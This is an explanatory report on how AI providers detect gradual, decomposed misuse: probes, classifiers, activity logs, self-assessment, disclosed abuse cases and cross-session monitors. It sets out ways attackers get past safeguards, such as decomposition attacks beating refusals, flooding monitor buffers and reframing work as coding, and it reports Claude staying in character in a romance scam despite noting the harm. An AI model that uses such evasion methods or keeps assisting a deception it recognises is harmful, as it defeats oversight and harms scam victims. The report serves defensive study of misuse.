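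Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that lacked the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Faults in the surrounding software also created jailbreaks during development, regardless of how good the classifier was.

The main problem for gradual misuse is that the tests measured only whether attackers could get openly harmful questions past the safeguards. The tests would not have registered a vulnerability if someone had asked only permitted questions and assembled the answers himself.

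### Google's probes and OpenAI's monitors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of what Google's detectors miss. It describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model. The study's probes check only what the user sends, and it leaves checking the model's answers to future work.

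The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt failed almost completely on prompts containing a lot of code. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 score −2 and ten consecutive ones score +8. The average is −1.9, which looks harmless. If the probe instead averages over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, it gets +8. The probe Google selected works this way, but also weights the tokens within each stretch.

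| Detector | Missed: attack request inside a very long prompt | Missed: conversation that escalates to an attack | False alarms: very long harmless prompts | False alarms: harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
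| Probe that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% |

The second column shows the test closest to gradual misuse. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the escalating conversations, and a full language model still missed more than an eighth. The last probe caught nearly all of them but would be unusable in practice, because it also flagged seven in ten harmless conversations about security. Even this test was fairly easy for the detectors, because the synthetic conversations all ended in an explicitly malicious request, which a careful misuse campaign could avoid.

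Google also uses a cascade. When the probe was unsure, in about 8% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the decision. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that a detector that keeps interrupting ordinary work would do more harm than good.

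OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, and *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, dates the first ones against cyberattacks to the previous model, GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, they monitor the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reads the card as saying that a suspicious pattern pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check decides whether to block it. A separate monitor first sorts conversations by topic and sends those on biology or computer security to a slower model that reasons about safety. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm instead of a topic.

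For Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from other conversations, which suggests it thinks context from a single conversation is not enough. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those figures reflect the models' own training rather than their classifiers.

### The safety margin, and what follows a flag

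Where a provider draws the line matters as much as how well the classifier detects it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts computer security work into four classes:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware and other malware.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
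- Benign use, such as debugging and installing repairs.

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the top two classes, including the daily work of honest professionals. The safety margin lies mostly in the third class, where Anthropic expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction. According to Anthropic, the margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a technique that gets slightly more past the classifiers unlocks work that was probably harmless anyway.

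The classes also have gaps. For example, the cyber classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware, although separate classifiers cover some related subjects.

When a classifier flags an exchange, the simplest response is to block the answer. Fable 5 instead shows the user a notice that a safeguard has intervened and passes the request to a less capable model, which for biology is now Opus 5. Honest users still get an answer and know why it may be worse, but misusers also learn which of their requests were flagged.

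Anthropic chose to hide one safeguard from users. In its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the company said it would make Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding a safeguard gives misusers less information they could use to evade it, but honest users affected by mistake may not realize it and so may not complain, which makes the provider less likely to discover the error.

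The provider can also let the answer through and record the exchange for review. A false alarm then interrupts nobody, but the user already has the answer. Reviewers can also use flags from live classifiers. In 2025 Anthropic suggested watching for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and OpenAI now makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. A user's history then affects how the next request is handled, which a classifier reading one conversation cannot do by itself.

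### The cost in wrongly blocked work

A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, averaged over all traffic. Most users would never notice, but the mistaken refusals fall mainly on people whose work resembles the forbidden subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Fable 5 shows how many harmless requests a classifier can block in one field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results. It argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules with outside experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less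 often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is of little use for professional drug research.

With Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic also loosened the computer security restrictions it had tightened during the June suspension. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises programmers around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. The 60% therefore does not measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

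The same announcement allows a rough estimate of how much the safeguards hinder capable users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results, because weaker models completed some of its tasks.

OpenAI also expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends. They may slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious connection to computer security.

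### Scattered within one context, or across many

In both the attacks that led to the exchange classifier and the escalating conversations in Google's tests, all the evidence is inside one context, however thinly the attacker has spread it. Developers can look for it by giving the classifier more of that context, or by designing a probe that does not dilute a short harmful passage. Probes have the further advantage that a language model computes its activations for each token from everything earlier in the context, so a late request can score high because of what came before it. Reading more of the context does not guarantee detection, as the missed conversations show.

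If a misuser splits a task across separate sessions, neither a better classifier nor a longer context window can recover the evidence that links the parts. A classifier gives identical text the same score regardless of who sent it, so it can flag the misuser's request only by also flagging the same request from an honest user.

A stricter threshold is of limited help against gradual misuse because it also flags more legitimate requests. Suppose a campaign consists of ten requests in separate sessions, each of a kind that honest researchers also make, and the classifier flags 1% of such requests more or less at random. The chance that it flags at least one of the ten is about 10%. If the provider lowers the threshold until the classifier flags 5% of such requests, the chance rises to 40%, and at 20% it reaches 89%. But an honest researcher who makes ten similar requests faces the same chances.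 At the 20% rate, the provider would block a fifth of legitimate requests of this kind and would be no better able to tell who was misusing the model.

The parts of a harmful project are often slightly more suspicious than the average honest request, so a stricter threshold catches a larger share of them than of honest ones. It also forces the misuser to split the work into smaller parts, which takes time and skill. The benefit shrinks as the parts become more ordinary. If a flag leads only to the refusal of that one request, the user can rephrase it.

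### Blocking the steps a campaign cannot do without

Classifiers can sometimes stop a campaign without recognising it, though. A project may have dozens of harmless steps and two or three that are indispensable and hard to disguise. If the classifiers block those steps for everybody, the project fails, even if nobody connects them with the rest. OpenAI bases its safeguards on the idea that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so it places barriers along the chain. Fable 5's ban on developing exploits works the same way. A criminal may get help researching a company and writing emails, but if he needs a new exploit to break in, he has to ask for something the classifiers block.

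This is probably the best argument for using classifiers against gradual misuse, and it is strongest when the step a malicious user cannot skip requires a frontier model. Biology requests blocked on Fable 5 go to Opus 5 because, according to Anthropic, Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much.

However, the argument depends on the step staying recognisable. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's refusal by presenting the work as ordinary coding. A step that the rule writers think is indivisible may also turn out to have parts that a weaker model can handle, or the misuser may find the missing piece in a textbook.

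Some campaigns contain no such step. To stop the Moscow procurement manager this way, a provider would also have had to block most of the world's purchasing departments.

When classifiers do work, they also block honest specialists, since the steps worth blocking are often the ones specialists most need help with. Providers offer these specialists separate access after vetting, as Anthropic does for security professionals and biologists. A provider also learns little about a user from a block alone. The user can return the next day with a different request, and the provider will recognise the campaign only if somebody compares the refused request with the ones it answered.

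## What does activity logging record, and what has it caught?

Comparing a refused request with earlier ones requires an activity log. A log can record each request and answer, along with the time, the account, payment details and the network address the request came from. If the model was working as an agent, the log can also include its tool calls, such as the commands it ran. Cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show how each kind of record can help.

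| Record | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | The purpose of work that looks routine in pieces | The Moscow procurement manager had Claude write briefings that described his purchases as a way round European trade controls |
| Tool calls | What an agent did, as well as what its user asked for | A hacking group's agent made thousands of calls to a decompiler, which turns finished software back into readable code |
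| Times | Work that runs to a schedule | The same group had thirteen agents collecting material as a scheduled job |
| Account details | Accounts opened for a single purpose | A reseller opened an account with a random email address shortly before using it |
| Payment data | Accounts set up to hide their owner | Accounts that Anthropic traced to Alibaba paid with virtual cards |
| Network data | Accounts that share equipment | Logins to the reseller's account came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used |

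Few people who ask for help with something harmful state their purpose in that request, but some explain it elsewhere. The procurement manager's briefings to his director described how the goods would travel through a third country, and anyone with access to the log could read those briefings alongside his routine requests for quotes.

Logs only help detect misuse if someone reads them, though, and there is far too much for people to read. On the busiest day of one campaign, the accounts linked to Alibaba had nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude. At one minute per exchange, reading them all would take about 6,250 people an eight-hour shift. Software therefore has to select what people read.

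### From a stored record to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* briefly outlines the six steps the company's investigators follow. They detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share their findings with governments, partners or the public. A case from May 2026 illustrates this process.

*Building safeguards for Claude* explains that Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect one kind of harm. The first sign came when the biology classifier automatically blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus.

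The classifier had blocked every exchange about the grant, so the matter could have ended there. Staff investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

They found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. But its developers had also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and false accounts, to build the platform. In those exchanges they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's safety blocks.

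Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform again under new identities. It now sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. The scientists still reached Claude through partners that stored nothing.

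Before banning a user, Anthropic may warn them or slow or limit their access, according to its *Usage Policy* (2026). Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* adds that it may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to accounts with repeated violations. Businesses that build products on Claude can act too, since they may know their users better than Anthropic does. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that they set up human review and restrict or remove users with high violation rates.

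Investigations also improve the live safeguards. After its review of the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous actors and extended its probes to cover behaviour typical of those actors.

All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. After an internal review, Anthropic removed an account that had been turning pro-Russian talking points into daily broadcasts. Anthropic's own detectors had apparently not flagged the account. Logs are useful in such cases because investigators can still search the exchanges when a tip arrives late.

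### Sorting conversations by subject

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented Clio, an early way of reading logs at scale, as a means of studying how people use AI without exposing individual users. Claude summarises conversations, sorts the summaries into groups and analyses the groups. According to Willison (2024), the system aims to filter out private details early in the process. Anthropic compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

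A classifier needs a definition of the harm it is looking for, but a system that groups summaries of requests can reveal harms nobody had thought to define. Suppose two hundred accounts ask for reviews of the same vitamin pill, each in the voice of a different satisfied customer. Each request is trivial on its own, but the scheme is obvious once the summaries are grouped together. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find coordinated abuse and to watch for unforeseen problems during major events and when Anthropic launched new features.

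The groups also revealed mistakes in the company's classifiers. According to *What LLM Users Want*, Clio found many users who had devised prompts that got sexually explicit role-play past a safety classifier. Clio also found groups of harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged and groups of harmful ones it had missed.

Sorting by subject works well when many people do the same thing, but in decomposition one person asks for many different things. Subject sorting would probably group each part of the Moscow campaign with thousands of legitimate requests. The parts are likely to be linked by an account or a recurring name, which is the kind of detail a privacy filter removes.

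### Having the model rate its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a method called self-assessment (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to judge the safety of the conversation. Claude returns a compact record stating whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The record also gives a one-sentence reason.

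The user doesn't see any of this, and it isn't added to the later conversation, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, 凤凰网 reports. Claude still has the intermediate results from processing the conversation in memory, so it needs to process only the added instruction and write a few more tokens. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again.

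Claude learned the task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to sample conversations and wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. The training corrected Claude only on the assessments, so that it would not learn to produce the harmful material in the conversations. In the second stage, Claude earned rewards for things like choosing the right category of harm and setting a priority close to the stronger model's.

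On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labels high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. The same article reports that this ability depends heavily on model size. At the same false positive rate, the smallest of four models tested caught about 16% and the largest caught 96%. In another test, the developers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and Claude recognised the missing type almost as well as before. This suggests that it relies on a general understanding of harm as well as on patterns from training.

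The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not recall of real misuse. Suppose a day's traffic contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 conversations, of which 600 are harmful and 200 are mistakes. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, or 624, and misses 176. It catches all 600 of the harmful conversations in that set if the 176 were all mistakes, but only 424 if they were all harmful. The same 78% agreement could therefore mean a real recall anywhere from 42% to 60%.

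It could also be higher, because self-assessment might catch some of the 400 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. The test would count those catches as false positives.

The figure is even less informative about gradual misuse, because the stronger classifier also evaluates conversations one at a time. The two systems could agree on every conversation and still both miss a campaign split across sessions.

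Anthropic partly makes up for this by combining the flags. According to 凤凰网, the system groups them by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. This works for concentrated misuse, but catching a user who sets off one weak flag a week would take a stateful monitor, because that user would not stand out on any single day.

Self-assessment has nevertheless found serious misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The system turned up more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led investigators to a ring using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate large-scale romance scams. The child abuse violations were hardly well hidden, given that so many came from one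 customer, but the existing detectors had still failed to pick them out.

Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes the system, which does not block anything, as passive monitoring alongside the live safeguards. It reports that Anthropic expects the system to miss some harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it. When tested as a live filter, the system reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes the small reduction to the feedback attackers get when they are blocked, which they do not get from a silent flag.

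O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model that has just given an answer is a poor judge, because a prompt that persuaded it to cooperate may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A separate classifier understands less but took no part in the conversation. O'Shei expects companies to use both.

One of Anthropic's fraud cases offers some support for each side. A Chinese app studio had Claude play thousands of invented people on dating apps that advertised their users as real. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Asking it afterwards for a safety rating could have made use of what it had noticed. In most of the sampled exchanges, however, the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and nothing in the conversation revealed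 the deception.

### Hacking campaigns

Companies disclose only some of the cases they catch. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as its most notable and novel rather than typical. Disclosed cases show what investigators can find in a log, but not what share of campaigns they find.

In late 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Zhang and colleagues recount that suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to attempt the break-ins, and that the model did most of the work on its own. AI CERTs, a vendor's blog, says the model carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but also cites researchers who urge caution because there has been little independent validation. A few months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a large extortion operation that also relied on Claude Code. It had also disclosed the case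 of a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware written by AI.

The September 2026 report describes a campaign by a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, against about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. At least two members were undergraduates. A lead agent split the reconnaissance among many other agents working in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could continue where the last had stopped.

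These saved notes may also have helped investigators. If the same target list appears in several sessions, an analyst can search for it and connect sessions that otherwise have little in common. Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the group. Before the bans, the group had copied hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

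Logs often reveal hacking only after the damage is done because the attacks are so fast. The same report describes an attack in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and holding it for ransom, went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A nightly review would be too late to stop such an attack, as would a ban that takes one to ten days.

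The account data in a log can also point to the wrong person. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used stolen Claude access keys throughout a month-long campaign of attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks. The requests arrived under the names of the keys' owners, mixed with the owners' own traffic. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic counted. If the provider had relied on the owners' reputations, it would have trusted these accounts.

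### Biology, where the log did not settle intent

The chikungunya application is one of five biological cases in the September report. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could help people recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers blocked the subject on the stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the two models' help was mainly clerical. The project was open and about as long as Anthropic expects a slow weapons campaign to be, or longer, and even the full conversations did not show a plan to hurt anybody.

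In the third case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account that the reseller had opened with a random email address. They sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed the request because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. An investigator who assumed that one person had sent all the messages would have misread the account's history.

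The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can be used to develop painkillers or poisons. The biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. One of the researchers told Claude to describe a toxin vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme. This is suspicious, but it could also reflect ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

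Anthropic banned the accounts in these two cases for evading its regional restrictions. These grounds, which came from the log, did not depend on what the toxins were for. A researcher doing the same work from a permitted country would not have broken that rule.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that classifiers cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, because they cannot reliably identify intent. It wants to combine them with stored records, checks on users and their institutions, and special access for those it trusts.

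### Fraud and propaganda

Fraud and propaganda have to reach the public, so investigators can compare what a model wrote with what appeared online. In one operation that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, six accounts on X posted comments that matched a batch generated by a single ChatGPT account, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). People working on a secret weapons project have no reason to publish anything investigators could match this way.

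OpenAI's other disclosures resemble Anthropic's. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including deceptive employment schemes and spam comments apparently from the Philippines. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, quotes OpenAI as saying it found such operations over three months by using AI as a "force multiplier" for its human investigators.

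In October OpenAI reported on a scam network apparently based in Cambodia and a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption. The February cases included romance scams, fake legal services and a state-linked harassment effort. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such actors rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models for different parts of their work.

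The dating-app studio also used several providers. Claude wrote the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and a third model edited profile pictures. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic notes that it often disrupts accounts in networks like this through broader detection of account abuse.

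Detection can also come before much harm is done. Anthropic traced about 70 apparently independent news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite political articles. The sites shared equipment, which connected them to one account. The agency had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real readers paid attention.

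### Copying a model takes millions of requests

The largest disclosed campaigns aimed instead to copy the model's abilities. Developers often train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic forbids others from secretly doing this with Claude on a large scale. Each exchange may be an ordinary programming task. As with other gradual misuse, the harm comes from the exchanges taken together.

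Anthropic reports such campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. It gives these figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
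| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These numbers come from Anthropic and concern its competitors. Anthropic also says that OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026.

A campaign of this size leaves many traces in a log. At its peak, Alibaba's network averaged more than 850 exchanges per account per day. It also added the same instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning. Anthropic looks for irregular activity in account data and tries to trace the accounts to an organisation, so that it can act against the whole network at once. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

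Spreading the work across more accounts makes each one look normal. Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges come to about 13 per account per day, fewer than many honest programmers need. The campaign was still visible when the accounts were viewed together, because it used more than a thousand of them and reached them through proxy services.

Someone seeking dangerous information may not need many queries or multiple accounts. If a novice's weapons project took sixty queries over ten weeks, it would average less than one a day. The novice could use a single account opened under their real name and paid for with an ordinary card. The metadata would look like that of millions of other customers, so an investigator would have to recognise the project from the content of the exchanges.

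## Can a monitor connect requests across sessions and accounts?

A monitor that keeps evidence from one request to the next can recognise some campaigns from the content of their exchanges. In experiments, these stateful monitors have caught more campaigns than monitors that judge each conversation separately, though often only modestly more. They have also raised more false alarms than a provider could accept. Their performance depends heavily on how much of a campaign they can read.

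### Reading one conversation as it grows

If all the parts of a task arrive in the same conversation, a monitor only has to read that conversation from the start. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han et al., 2025) uses a small language model as a sequential monitor, which evaluates each new request together with all the earlier ones.

To test the monitor, the researchers compiled DecomposedHarm, which contains 4,634 questions, image requests and agent tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A carefully prompted monitor achieved a defence success rate of 93%, outperforming stronger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks, and they concluded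 that guarding against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

DecomposedHarm scores monitors leniently, however. It credits any alarm up to the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so an alarm at the first message counts as much as one based on solid evidence. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore measured when the alarm came. They turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences from DecomposedHarm into complete agent runs, and added versions with unrelated requests mixed in. In each harmful run they marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The table gives their results for monitors built on Google's Gemma 4, which were allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless runs.

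| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful runs flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model call has picked out | 93.2% | 49.5% |

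When the monitor read the whole conversation, it flagged around 95% of harmful runs, up from 78%. But most of the first flags fell outside the window, nearly always because they came too early. Some were only slightly early, because the monitor reacted to the user's message just before the agent acted on it. Others fell on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early alarm is better than a late one if a campaign is under way, but at that stage the provider has little evidence that the user is dishonest.

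A 10% false positive rate is also a lenient standard for the monitors. *TwinGate* (2026), which presents a monitor for traffic that nobody can trace to individual users, calls a competing monitor with a rate above 10% practically unusable. The agent runs were also synthetic, since a single Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and made up its tools' replies.

Pramod and colleagues also tested runs in which the agent refused as soon as it came to something harmful. With most of the models tested, even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. That makes sense if a monitor's only job is to block, but a provider trying to piece together a campaign can still use a refused request as evidence of what the user is after.

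None of these monitors remembers anything once the conversation ends, so a user who opens a new session starts with a clean record.

### Keeping a history for each account

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested monitors that follow an account through all its sessions. They needed questions where a safeguarded model's help would make a real difference to a misuser, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge, to be more dangerous. They kept a question only if strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% met these criteria, leaving 50 questions on biology, plus a separate set of 15 on cybersecurity. The researchers relied on agreement among the models instead of an expert's check, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

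Decomposition helped most with the best-guarded models. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far less, and the best jailbreak scored higher than decomposition on it, at 88.7% against 82%. Not all the parts of the decomposed questions were innocuous, since GPT-5 answered only about half of them.

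Brown and colleagues measured detectability as the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of decomposed questions. After further training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on decomposed questions.

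Those scores are for single prompts. The simplest way to use an account's history is to give the classifier as many of the account's most recent prompts as fit in its context, which was fewer than 100 in this study. This worked when about half of the prompts were harmful, but failed when the attacker sent many harmless prompts between the harmful ones, because the earlier harmful prompts no longer fit in the context.

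Brown and colleagues replaced the recent prompts with a buffer of the 30 most suspicious prompts the account had ever sent. A second model then reads the buffer and decides whether to cut the user off. Suppose 20 of a user's 400 prompts belong to a harmful project and are spread evenly. The latest 100 prompts contain about five of them, but the buffer can hold all 20 if each looks more suspicious than nearly all the user's other prompts.

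With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the detection score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With Llama Guard, which is specially trained but much smaller, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the history seems to help a more capable model more. Adding many harmless prompts raised the false positive rate of every classifier, and Brown and colleagues found that decomposition could often still get past the detectors.

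The buffer also misses any part of a project that looks entirely harmless, however important it is to the whole, because the classifier that fills the buffer gives that part a low score. The experiment made a hard comparison, though, because its "harmless" users asked about parts of other hazardous-knowledge questions and so resembled working biologists more than the general public. A monitor might more easily distinguish a misuser from ordinary users, such as people asking for recipes.

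### Counting what a user has collected

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, records which attack capabilities each session produces rather than ranking prompts by how suspicious they look. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires, such as working code or usable instructions. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks each listed capability as 1 if the session produced it and 0 if it did not. It ignores the user's messages because a user can present almost any request as homework, whereas an answer has to be usable to help.

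Magnet then combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a capability that any session has produced stays marked for good:

inventory = session 1 OR session 2 OR session 3 ...

Suppose an attack requires five capabilities. A user's first session produces 10000, the second and third both produce 00100, and the fourth produces 00010. The inventory is then 10110, or three of the five. If the provider's threshold is 60%, Magnet flags the user and can list the capabilities that led to the flag. The third session added nothing because it repeated the second, and any number of sessions unrelated to the attack would also add nothing.

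Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Keeps the 20 messages most similar to known attacks | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% |

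Magnet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84%, so its precision can be calculated from that score and its recall. The detector that keeps 20 messages uses a method from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), a benchmark of 26 types of attack that span several sessions.

Most of the gain came from looking across sessions at all. The increase from 72% to 75% could easily be chance, since it amounts to about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks. Isak and Dressman think Magnet's real advantage is that nobody can flood it. When they repeated one session's messages 25 times, the copies crowded other evidence out of the rival detector's 20 places, and its recall fell to 43%, while Magnet's was 66%. With 15 copies, however, the rival detector was ahead by 71% to 62%, so these figures are noisy too.

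Magnet can only recognise attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. The experiments covered two such attacks, phishing and an improvised incendiary device, and assumed that the attacker uses one account and doesn't try to evade the detector.

The permanent inventory could also cause trouble for honest users. Over a year or two, a web developer who builds login pages and writes automatic emails for different clients will collect several of the things a phisher needs. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories and found that all three detectors still performed well. That test doesn't measure how many long, honest histories would eventually cross the threshold. Letting old entries expire would help such users, but it would also help attackers who spread their requests out over time.

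### Grouping similar requests from many accounts

An inventory for each account is of little use if the attacker has twenty accounts. Brown and colleagues (2026) therefore grouped requests by topic, regardless of who sent them. They expected the parts of one attack to have something in common, such as the software they concern, even after the attacker had disguised each part.

Their monitor runs while users wait for their answers, and it handles each request in five steps:

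1. A standard monitor reads the request within its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar vectors.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster of earlier requests and picks the nearest. If none is near enough, the request starts a new cluster.
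4. The system adds the request and its score to the cluster's stored evidence, which it keeps free of duplicates and sorts by suspicion.
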